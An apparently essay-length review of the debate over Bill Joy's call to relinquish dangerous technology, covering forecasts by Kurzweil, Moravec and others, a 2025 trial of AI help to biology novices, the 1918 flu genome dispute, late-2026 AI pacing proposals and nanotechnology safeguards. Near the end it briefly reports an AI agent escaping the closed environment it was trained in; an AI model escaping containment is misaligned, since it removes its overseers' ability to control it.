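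John Koza tried to quantify the difficulty. He worked on genetic programming, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the better ones and recombines them over many generations. He assumed the brain has about 10<sup>12</sup> connections, each handling a signal in about a thousandth of a second, which makes 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. He called one second's worth a "brain-second". His evolved programs began to give results comparable to human performance once they had used one to three brain-seconds of computing. According to a post on the Extropians' mailing list, this took months on standard PCs, and the number was a "huge barrier to machine intelligence".

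Koza's estimate was less of a barrier than it sounds, because anyone who trusted the hardware trend could use it to predict when computers would match the brain. By that estimate, a computer performing a billion operations per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to do what a brain does in one. It would have to be a million times faster to keep up, and Joy expected that increase by 2030. Koza may have set the number of connections too low, since Kurzweil put it at a hundred trillion, a hundred times higher. But a hundredfold error would delay the match by fewer than seven doublings, or about ten years at Joy's rate.

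Some of the Extropians saw this at once. Billy Brown replied that a machine capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second was already under construction for around $100 million, and that million-dollar systems would be as powerful in a decade or so. This was somewhat optimistic, since no computer ran at that speed until 2008. Robert Bradbury wrote that the materials of a brain cost a few dollars, and that a brain is expensive because training it takes so long. Once people understood the training and could copy the result, he argued, intelligence would be "very cheap". Today's AI companies work in much this way, spending heavily to train a model and then being able to run any number of copies.

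Hans Moravec began with physical robots. In his talk *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he recalled that in 1979 the Stanford cart, an early mobile robot, needed about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. By 2000 a robot could have a computer that ran a billion instructions per second, which he thought roughly equal to a guppy's nervous system. That was just enough for the robot to build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings once a second.

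He expected that before 2010 there would be a robot vacuum cleaner that could map a house. Perhaps as soon as 2010, it would lead to a "universal robot", about as capable as a lizard, that could do many chores by loading different programs. A second generation, about ten years later, would learn from experience, like a mouse. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulated world before carrying them out, and the fourth would reason abstractly. He thought all this would take thirty or forty years.

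### Dertouzos and Gilder

Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT, doubted that faster hardware led to intelligence. "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter," he wrote in his column for MIT Technology Review. He also thought people could hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo, as Joy asked, when they could not say whether nuclear power had been good or bad after fifty years of it.

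The magazine printed a letter from Kurzweil with a rejoinder. In this exchange, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil said that machines were already getting smarter. He had recently talked with someone who spoke only German, while a computer translated both sides aloud. He added that a machine could be dangerous without reaching human intelligence, and that self-replication need not be harder to achieve than intelligence. Computer viruses already copied themselves without being intelligent, and engineered biological viruses were "not far behind". He reported a consensus among specialists that self-replicating nanotechnology would be feasible "in the 2020s, if not sooner".

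Dertouzos was unimpressed by the translator. His own laboratory had systems that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only if the speaker stuck to a narrow subject, such as the weather or airline bookings. He defined intelligence as the ability to reason, even imperfectly, using common sense, and he did not consider these systems intelligent. He thought nobody had grounds to say whether machines would ever be intelligent, and he objected to people who presented wild ideas to the public as inevitable.

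Kurzweil's point about replication is the strongest in the exchange. A virus can replicate without intelligence, so doubts about artificial intelligence don't weaken Joy's fear of an engineered plague. Dertouzos was right that speed alone does not make a machine intelligent, and Kurzweil's translator was weak evidence. But Dertouzos's uncertainty did not justify dismissing Joy, because if nobody can tell whether a dangerous machine is possible, there is some reason to prepare for it.

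George Gilder, whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, attacked Joy's essay in "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!", which he wrote with Richard Vigilante for the *American Spectator* in 2001. They opposed relinquishment and made light of the dangers. In a published reply, Kurzweil again agreed with Joy's critics about relinquishment and with Joy about feasibility. Freeman Dyson also had doubts about nanorobots, based on physics.

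### The forecasts in late 2026

In March 2016, sixteen years after the symposium, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions by training on human games and on games the program played against itself. Holland was right that faster chips alone would not be enough, but he did not foresee how well learning methods would turn extra computing power into better software. Because of those methods, the hardware trend mattered far more than he had allowed.

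The same general approach later produced large language models. AI systems now hold open-ended conversations, write complex software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The narrow systems Dertouzos described are long out of date, and it is hard to deny that their successors reason at least imperfectly, which was all his definition required.

Systems without bodies learned to reason and converse years before anyone sold a universal household robot in quantity. Moravec had predicted the reverse, with abstract reasoning coming last, after decades in which robots learned to move about and handle things. Holland's point about the lizard has therefore proved more accurate than his remark about software. Moravec was roughly right about when robot vacuum cleaners that map a house would go on sale, which happened around 2010.

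Kurzweil's main forecast for AI is not yet due. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, notes that he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year when an AI will be able to do everything a human being can. The forecasts with dates compare as follows:

| Forecast | Made by | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics becomes "enormously lucrative" | Joy, 2000 | 2010 | Missed; computers still use silicon |
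| A universal household robot | Moravec, 2000 | About 2010 | Missed |
| The breakthrough to assemblers | Joy, 2000 | 2020 | Missed; no assembler exists |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Kurzweil, 2001 | About 2026 | None exists |
| AI that can do everything a human can | Kurzweil | 2029 | Not yet due |
| An intelligent robot becomes possible | Joy, 2000 | 2030 | Not yet due |

The forecasts about nanotechnology were the least accurate. Chemists have made molecules with moving parts, and three of them shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2016, but nobody has built an assembler. The biologist who said a hundred years has so far been closer to the truth than Kurzweil, who had used the biologist's forecast to show how the linear view misleads people. Kurzweil was more careful in October 2000, when he put self-replicating nanotechnology "probably more than two decades" away without giving a latest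 date.

Joy dropped his earlier doubts about nanotechnology in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics was now practical. He expected the molecular electronics industry to earn large profits and draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology. The industry never grew as he expected, and even if it had, engineers who could make a molecular switch would still have been far from making a machine that builds other machines.

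Both men had expected engineered pathogens first, then self-replicating nanotechnology, and finally machines that rival human intelligence. Artificial intelligence has overtaken nanotechnology, which weakens Joy's argument about gray goo and strengthens the one he took from Kaczynski about dependence on machines.

### Whether knowledge is enough in biology

An experiment in summer 2025 bears on Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough for mass destruction. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main laboratory methods.

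The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet but no AI. In the other, 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them written procedures, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

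Five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

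AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group that had it, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

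These results are far less dramatic than those from written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based biology problems, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. AI evidently helps much more with answering questions than with handling cells, which people learn largely by watching and practising.

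Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" looks too strong given these results. About 94 percent of the novices failed, even though they all had the published knowledge and a free laboratory, and half had an AI adviser that did better than most experts on written tests. Real attackers would also have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory, which the trial did for its participants. But nine beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and Joy feared what a single person might do. The madman in *The White Plague* was a trained molecular biologist, and a trial of novices cannot show how much AI would help someone like that.

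The trial also does not rule out that AI makes a difference. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also did simplified tasks separately and never had to carry out a whole project.

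The models are now more than a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier systems could do. In a related survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

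## Whether research could be given up

Kurzweil and Joy agreed that the dangers were real but disagreed about how much research to give up. In "Promise and Peril", Kurzweil treated relinquishment as a matter of degree. At one extreme was Kaczynski, who would have renounced modern technology altogether. Joy, as Kurzweil read him, proposed the less drastic course of giving up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up specific dangerous designs and carry on with the rest of the field.

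Kurzweil's first example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, under which nanotechnologists would not develop anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. His second was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. It would still allow Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which the instructions come from a central server. These rules permit nearly all of nanotechnology, but they don't work for biology, where every bacterium copies itself in nature from its own DNA. Kurzweil's scheme therefore offered the least protection against engineered pathogens, the danger he and Joy expected to come first.

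Joy may not have wanted to close down whole fields. He thought that golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care, and he wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies". But he never said which ones, and most of his critics assumed he meant whole fields. He also wanted to limit knowledge, which is harder to confine than a design. Kurzweil thought that any disagreement between them was over how finely to choose what to give up: "If Bill and I disagree, it's on the granularity of relinquishment."

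### The case against giving up whole fields

Kurzweil argued that the benefits and dangers of technology are entangled. He quoted an unnamed "observer" who had written that modern technology is a unified system, so nobody can discard the bad parts and keep the good ones. The observer's example was medicine, which needs progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, as well as expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically advanced society can supply. Kurzweil then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski, a trick he had used before in his book. He agreed with Kaczynski about the entanglement but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the dangers.

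If the entanglement were as complete as Kaczynski claimed, it would rule out fine-grained relinquishment too, because a single design is also part of the system. Kurzweil's argument works only if fields are entangled but individual designs can be separated. This is plausible for nanotechnology, since a doctor who wants drug-delivering particles has no use for a machine that can replicate in the wild. It is less plausible for biology, where knowing how a virus spreads helps both vaccine makers and people who want to use it as a weapon.

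Kurzweil also thought that nanotechnology had no centre that anyone could shut down. He saw it as the inevitable result of a general trend toward making things smaller, which many projects were pursuing for different reasons. A company or country that dropped out would be committing "economic suicide". Chris Markham, a release engineer at Adobe, wrote in Wired's *Rants & Raves* that the situation was a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do.

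The record since 2000 is evidence against calling such technology "inevitable". Chipmakers went on shrinking transistors for another quarter of a century, but nobody built an assembler, a molecular machine that could copy itself. Many projects contributed to miniaturization, while work on assemblers was a small, separate effort that never attracted much money. Michael Lyons, a corporate lawyer, had objected in Wired to people who talked about computing as an evolutionary force. If a virus killed everyone tomorrow, he wrote, biological evolution would continue, but the "evolution" of computers would stop.

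In his most emotional argument, Kurzweil asked whether society should tell millions of people with cancer that it was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same technology. Gregg Easterbrook, an editor at *The New Republic*, made a similar case about food. He cited projections that the world would need 40 percent more agricultural output within 25 years, and called genetically engineered crops "morally essential". But he mostly agreed with Joy about engineering people and creating artificial life, so he distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable uses of genetics.

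Joy had not asked anyone to cancel all bioengineered treatments. The argument still has some force against him, because nobody knows in advance which line of research will lead to a cure, and a limit on knowledge could block a cure that nobody has imagined yet.

Kurzweil warned that a ban on a broad area of technology would drive it underground, where work would continue without ethics or regulation and terrorists would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Merkle, Moravec and John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, made the same argument. Gilmore expected a secret laboratory to make a breakthrough and use it, in commerce or in war, against people who had no defence ready. Jim Clark, the founder of Netscape, recalled that Einstein had feared the Germans would build an atomic bomb if America did not. Clark thought an "enlightened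 group" should make the dangerous discoveries first.

### Max More's reply

The Extropians' answer was more combative. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He began by saying that Joy had attended one Foresight conference in 1989 and showed no sign of knowing the literature, including twelve years of work by the Extropians.

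More was right that Joy had ignored the Extropians, but the rest of his charge was careless. Joy's essay discusses Drexler's *Engines of Creation* at some length and mentions the Foresight Institute. More also wrote that Joy's alarm began when he heard Kurzweil talking with Moravec, but Kurzweil was talking with Searle.

More credited Kurzweil with the argument that relinquishment could not work. Joy had hoped that people "could agree, as a species" about where they were headed. More replied that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them wealth, health and military power, and that they had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He called Joy's idea "a utopian fantasy worthy of the most blinkered hippies of the '60s", and thought that enforcing it would create a dystopia.

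The nuclear example is weaker than More supposed. Over eighty years after the first test, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many others that could have built them have not. Treaties, alliances and the scarcity of the materials slowed the spread without stopping it. The technologies Joy feared would be harder to restrain because they would not need scarce materials.

Max More accepted fine-grained relinquishment for "those willing to play this game". He mentioned Drexler's suggestion that nanomachines should stop working unless supplied with an ingredient rare in nature. But he expected less cautious or less benevolent developers to refuse even these limits. He therefore argued that open societies should develop the technologies faster, because only the most advanced knowledge would protect them from attacks and accidents elsewhere.

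He declined to discuss genetic engineering because he considered it "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence. Judging by the evidence to date, he was wrong to rank nanotechnology so far above biology. But he took runaway AI seriously at a time when, as he admitted, AI seemed to move further away with every step forward. He proposed that people merge with it, through electronic devices connected to the body, until the machines "become part of us". He borrowed the phrase "embrace and extend" from business strategy and recommended that Joy study Microsoft. Joy probably knew that strategy well, since his company, Sun, was suing Microsoft at the time over its altered version of Java.

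In his ethical argument, More compared Joy with the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who held that you should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might save you from eternal damnation. By the same reasoning, relinquishment is the right choice if it sacrifices little and greatly lowers the risk of extinction. More denied both conditions. He thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding, and that partial relinquishment would make disaster more likely by "disarming the responsible".

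A little algebra shows what this argument depends on. Let *s* be the chance that everyone complies. Let *a* be the amount by which full compliance lowers the risk of catastrophe, and *b* the amount by which partial compliance raises it. Attempting relinquishment then lowers the overall risk only if:

*s* × *a* > (1 − *s*) × *b*

With a 5 percent chance of full compliance, *a* has to be more than 19 times as large as *b*. More put *s* close to zero, so for him almost any positive *b* is enough to reject giving up the research. But he offered little evidence that *b* is positive, beyond comparing Joy to Neville Chamberlain. It could be negative, because if responsible researchers stop publishing dangerous results, the irresponsible ones who carry on have less to copy.

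More also considered the people who would die during a delay. He described aging and death as a "serial extinction" that people ignore because it happens one person at a time. Around 2000, roughly 50 million of the world's six billion people died each year. If the new technologies would have ended death entirely, an assumption generous to More, a year's delay would mean 50 million more deaths, the same as the expected deaths from a 0.8 percent chance that everybody dies. A year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be expected to save more lives than it lost, even without counting anyone yet to be born. The argument from suffering, though strong against a delay that achieves nothing, is much weaker if delay reduces the danger at all.

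Such calculations would not have persuaded More, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds, it would not be the most ethical choice for someone who values an unfettered search for knowledge. He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who says that cautious people ask how man can be preserved, and who asks instead how man can be overcome. More was entitled to accept that risk for himself, but the other six billion people would also bear it, and he had just used their disagreement as an argument against Joy.

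### The fear of a police state

More postponed a third argument, that relinquishment would produce authoritarian control and still fail. Peter Trei, a software engineer at RSA Security, had made part of it two days after the magazine went on sale. In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, Trei (2000) wrote to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of people who wanted to use encryption to protect privacy from governments. He was worried because he thought Joy was no nut and had "reputation capital to burn". He thought anyone who wanted to tighten control over people would find the article "manna from heaven" and cite it to restrict privacy and anonymity.

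Gilmore said enforcement might involve a worldwide police state that would find, monitor and imprison people who investigated forbidden technologies. He thought it would work "about as well as the drug war" and destroy the right to be left alone. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine, technology and society at UCLA, argued that people would never agree to give up advanced technology unless a disaster came first. The only way to seriously delay it would then be "an intrusive totalitarian solution globally". On the Extropians' mailing list, *Responses to Joy in Wired* imagined an "Index of Forbidden Works" and predicted that both Greenpeace and the Moral Majority would propose entries for it.

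Joy drew some of this criticism by calling for inspections on an unprecedented scale. The Register (2000), a British technology news site, wrote within days that his scheme "does not seem to be very practical".

Gilmore's comparison with drugs fits a ban on a whole field better than a ban on a weapon. Drug laws fail largely because millions of people want to buy drugs. Hardly anyone wants to buy a weapon like gray goo, but millions would want a forbidden cure for cancer, and somebody would sell it to them.

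### Whether a narrow ban would also go underground

Kurzweil did not explain why his own bans would avoid the problem he saw in Joy's. A terrorist who wants a self-replicating weapon wants the design that Kurzweil would forbid. Max More recognized this, so he trusted faster development instead.

Narrow bans have the advantage that most researchers can do what they want without breaking them, so fewer people have a reason to hide. The international ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, worked in roughly this way. Smugglers sold CFCs after the ban and some factories made them illegally, but most manufacturers switched to legal substitutes, and emissions fell dramatically. The ban is a good precedent for cases where a legal substitute gives people what they want, but we can learn little from it about people who want to cause harm, because no legal substitute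 would satisfy them.

A narrow ban also makes cheating easier. The cheat can read the journals, buy the equipment and hire trained people, since only the last step is forbidden, and Joy warned that the last step might not be large or hard. But an open field also keeps many honest experts in practice, and they may notice the cheat or build a defence against him. In his letter to *Wired*, Kurzweil conceded that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself, but said it would give people "more time" to develop defences.

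The underground argument also assumes that hidden researchers would make good progress. Terrorists have mostly borrowed from open science, and a ban would cut them off from new results, suppliers and trained colleagues. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members in the early 1990s. It killed people with the nerve gas sarin, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. Governments are better able to run a hidden programme because they can pay thousands of people and give them well-equipped laboratories. A ban therefore gives more reason to worry about states than about terrorists, who were Kurzweil's example.

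Enforcing a narrow ban could require a lot of surveillance. Besides ethical guidelines, Kurzweil wanted regulatory bodies and "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations". He noted that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out words in telephone calls. He also mentioned the controversies at the time over proposals to give the police a "trap door" into encrypted messages and over Carnivore, the FBI's system for reading email. He called the balance between privacy and protection a profound challenge but did not say where he would strike it.

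Inspectors may have to pry more to enforce a narrow ban than a broad one. If all nanotechnology were illegal, the existence of a nanotechnology laboratory would prove a violation, but if only certain designs were illegal, inspectors would have to look inside every laboratory and understand the work. Joy himself wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. A narrow ban would put far fewer people in prison, but Gilmore's worry about monitoring applies to Kurzweil's plan as well as Joy's. The United States greatly expanded its electronic surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, without relinquishing any of the technologies in Joy's essay.

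In a letter, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he liked the idea of granularity but warned, "Categories of relinquishment that require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad." If only a swarm of nanomachines could detect and destroy an illegal swarm, for example, the police would have to keep the technology that everyone else had given up. The technology would still be dangerous, and the police would have no rivals to restrain them.

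Vinge's test separates the cases better than Kurzweil's scale does, because it depends on how people would enforce a ban. A narrow ban can fail the test if people need the banned machine to enforce it. A ban on biological weapons can pass, since inspectors don't need biological weapons to look for a weapons factory.

### Joy's precedent

Joy's main example of successful relinquishment was biological weapons, but several of the objections to giving up whole fields don't apply to them. The United States gave up the weapons and kept medical research, so no patient lost a treatment. Most of the weapons programmes belonged to governments, which could order them to stop without building a police state.

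The precedent also counts against More's claim that unilateral relinquishment is unilateral disarmament. The United States did give up its biological weapons unilaterally, and the Soviet Union then cheated on a huge scale, but America did not suffer a biological attack or a decisive military loss as a result. This fits Joy's point that a powerful country that develops such weapons mainly gives its weaker enemies something to copy. America also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it had little need of biological weapons and lost fairly little by giving them up.

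But the Americans gave up only weapons work and continued to study germs, which puts them closer to Kurzweil's position than to the one he attributed to Joy. The Soviet programme also confirms that work can continue in secret, and the treaty had no inspectors to find it. The precedent therefore supports giving up a weapon, even unilaterally, but offers much less support for the part of Joy's plan that his critics found frightening, in which inspectors would police commercial research across the world.

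### Joy and Kurzweil on the 1918 flu

Five years after the *Wired* essay, Joy and Kurzweil found a case they agreed on. In October 2005, American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. The Department of Health and Human Services published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. On 9 October Kurzweil called for the data to be removed, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005).

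Kurzweil and Joy (2005) then wrote *A recipe for destruction* for the *New York Times*, calling the publication of the genome "extremely foolish" and the genome itself "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". They thought that making the virus would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a blueprint, because it required no plutonium or enriched uranium. They wrote that an atomic bomb could kill up to a million people in a modern city, while a highly contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions, or hundreds of millions by some estimates.

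The journal *Science* had agreed to print the research only if the full genome was published. Supporters said the data would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics, including bird flu. Kurzweil and Joy answered that the researchers could have published particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, and shared the full sequence only with scientists who gave security assurances. They called for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological viruses.

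Both men had changed their positions. In 2000 Joy had dismissed shields against genetic engineering as unachievable in the time available, but now he was calling for a huge programme to build them. Kurzweil's examples in "Promise and Peril" were machines that nobody should build, but the 1918 genome was information, and restricting it comes close to what Joy meant by limiting knowledge. The genome also gave fine-grained relinquishment a biological example, which it had lacked.

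Their agreement did not extend to giving up research itself. They objected to publishing the sequence but did not say that the scientists should have left the virus alone. They also did not address who should decide. A federal advisory board on biosecurity, the kind of oversight Kurzweil had recommended, had reviewed the work before publication and supported printing it. It was also too late to withdraw the genome, which is still public. They admitted that "un-publishing" it was like trying to get horses back into a barn, much as Joy had written in 2000 that ideas cannot go back in a box.

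### The pacing proposals of November 2026

The closest current parallel is the attempt by AI companies to slow themselves down. Nanotechnology research was not concentrated in a few places, but training the strongest AI models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide and that only a few companies can afford. The main obstacle to slowing down is that competitors can openly continue.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,386 signatories, employees of AI companies say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of AI development. In September, several industry leaders, including Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for a slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026)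 pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time, but listed competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up. Kurzweil and More had said much the same about Joy's plan. But Amodei also wanted companies to slow down, and he announced that Anthropic had begun to do so.

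The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He considered six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

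The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less impressed by the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. He thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

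Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Lifland expected this to have more effect than the pretraining delay, because the wait would recur with every model. He estimated that if the promise stayed in force throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

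Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would use the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's.

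The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

Anthropic's delay is evidence against the strongest form of the argument from competition, that nobody will ever hold back alone. The estimate of two to three days comes from a model of the future and concerns a company that postponed one stage of its work and continued the others, so it does not show that unilateral restraint is useless. A company that stopped all its capabilities research would presumably slow its own progress more, but its rivals might overtake it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer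 than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed an agreement among companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Like Kurzweil's plan, this would forbid only part of the field, though the forbidden part would shrink over time.

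The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Joy's plan had the same gaps. These gaps matter more in a race, because a company that cannot check on its rivals has little reason to trust them.

OpenAI had also held back on its own. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was being trained. The other company delayed without such an accident. Both are still competing at the frontier, and neither has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose that position.

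## Whether defences could keep pace

Many of Joy's critics expected the same machines he did, so they could not dismiss the dangers he described. Instead of giving up research, they proposed developing defences faster than anyone could develop threats. Engineers would design replicators that could not multiply outside a factory. The world would also need something like an immune system to find and destroy any dangerous replicator that somebody released anyway.

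### The broadcast architecture

A bacterium carries a complete plan of itself in its DNA, and so did the assembler that Drexler described in 1986. Merkle's broadcast architecture removes the plan from the machine. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle explain that a central computer, ideally one large enough for people to see and control, stores the design and works out every step. It sends the steps to a great many molecular constructors, for instance as pulses of pressure. Each constructor can carry out a few simple commands but has no record of what it is building. The operators can have the constructors build more constructors, or something else, by changing the plan they broadcast.

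If a constructor leaks out of the factory, it may find energy and raw materials, but it receives no instructions, so it builds nothing. It remains a single machine, whereas Drexler's original replicator would have become 68 billion in ten hours. The operators can also halt every constructor in the factory by switching off the transmitter.

Freitas and Merkle compare this arrangement to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. The comparison explains how the arrangement works but not why it would be safe, since a cell carries its nucleus wherever it goes. Kurzweil hoped that engineers would eventually make living cells safer by replacing their DNA with nanomachines that got their codes from a secure server, but this would do nothing about existing germs.

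Mike Linksvayer, who heard Merkle present the idea at the Stanford symposium, was unconvinced. In an exchange with Clements and Billy Brown on the Extropians' mailing list, he said that putting the instructions inside a nanomachine seemed very cheap. If so, anyone who wanted a runaway replicator could store them there. Linksvayer also thought that machines controlled by broadcast, "having security bugs, can be broadcast bad instructions". An intruder who took over the channel could command every constructor within range.

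Brown replied that there would be far fewer control computers to protect and each could have more backup systems. That makes a break-in harder but has no effect on a builder who never adopts the architecture. Merkle had a good way to prevent accidents, but Joy was also worried about deliberate attacks by people like Kaczynski.

### The Foresight guidelines

The nanotechnologists tried to turn such ideas into professional rules. According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler, Merkle, Christine Peterson and others met in Monterey, California, to draft them in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June 2000, two months after the essay. The drafters followed the example of the rules biologists had adopted for gene-splicing in the 1970s, and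 the Foresight Institute hoped that voluntary controls would spare researchers "reflexive, or poorly informed" ones imposed from outside.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces the main provisions. The central rule is the one Kurzweil cited, against replicators that can copy themselves in nature. The guidelines also discourage designs that can evolve, and they recommend several safeguards that engineers could combine:

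- The machine needs an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- It depends on broadcast instructions to replicate, and in some cases to operate at all.
- It stops working on a fixed date.
- It leaves an audit trail, so that investigators can trace where a replicator came from.
- If it does carry its own plan, the plan is in code, and any copying error scrambles the whole of it.

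The last safeguard is meant to prevent evolution. When a bacterium miscopies one letter of its DNA, the offspring usually survives, and occasionally the change makes it hardier. The safeguard would make one wrong letter turn the entire plan into nonsense, so the faulty copy could not reproduce and natural selection would have no variants to act on. Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the document and wondered whether living cells had evolved similar codes to keep viruses out. He thought the guidelines "a bit too cautious" but added that people could relax them later.

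The rules had little force. The drafters suggested cheaper insurance for companies that complied and proposed denying the technology and its markets to those that refused. Zyvex, a nanotechnology firm in Texas, was the first company to endorse the guidelines. It employed Merkle and Freitas, who had helped write them. In 2003 the House of Representatives borrowed from the guidelines when it called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. The final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

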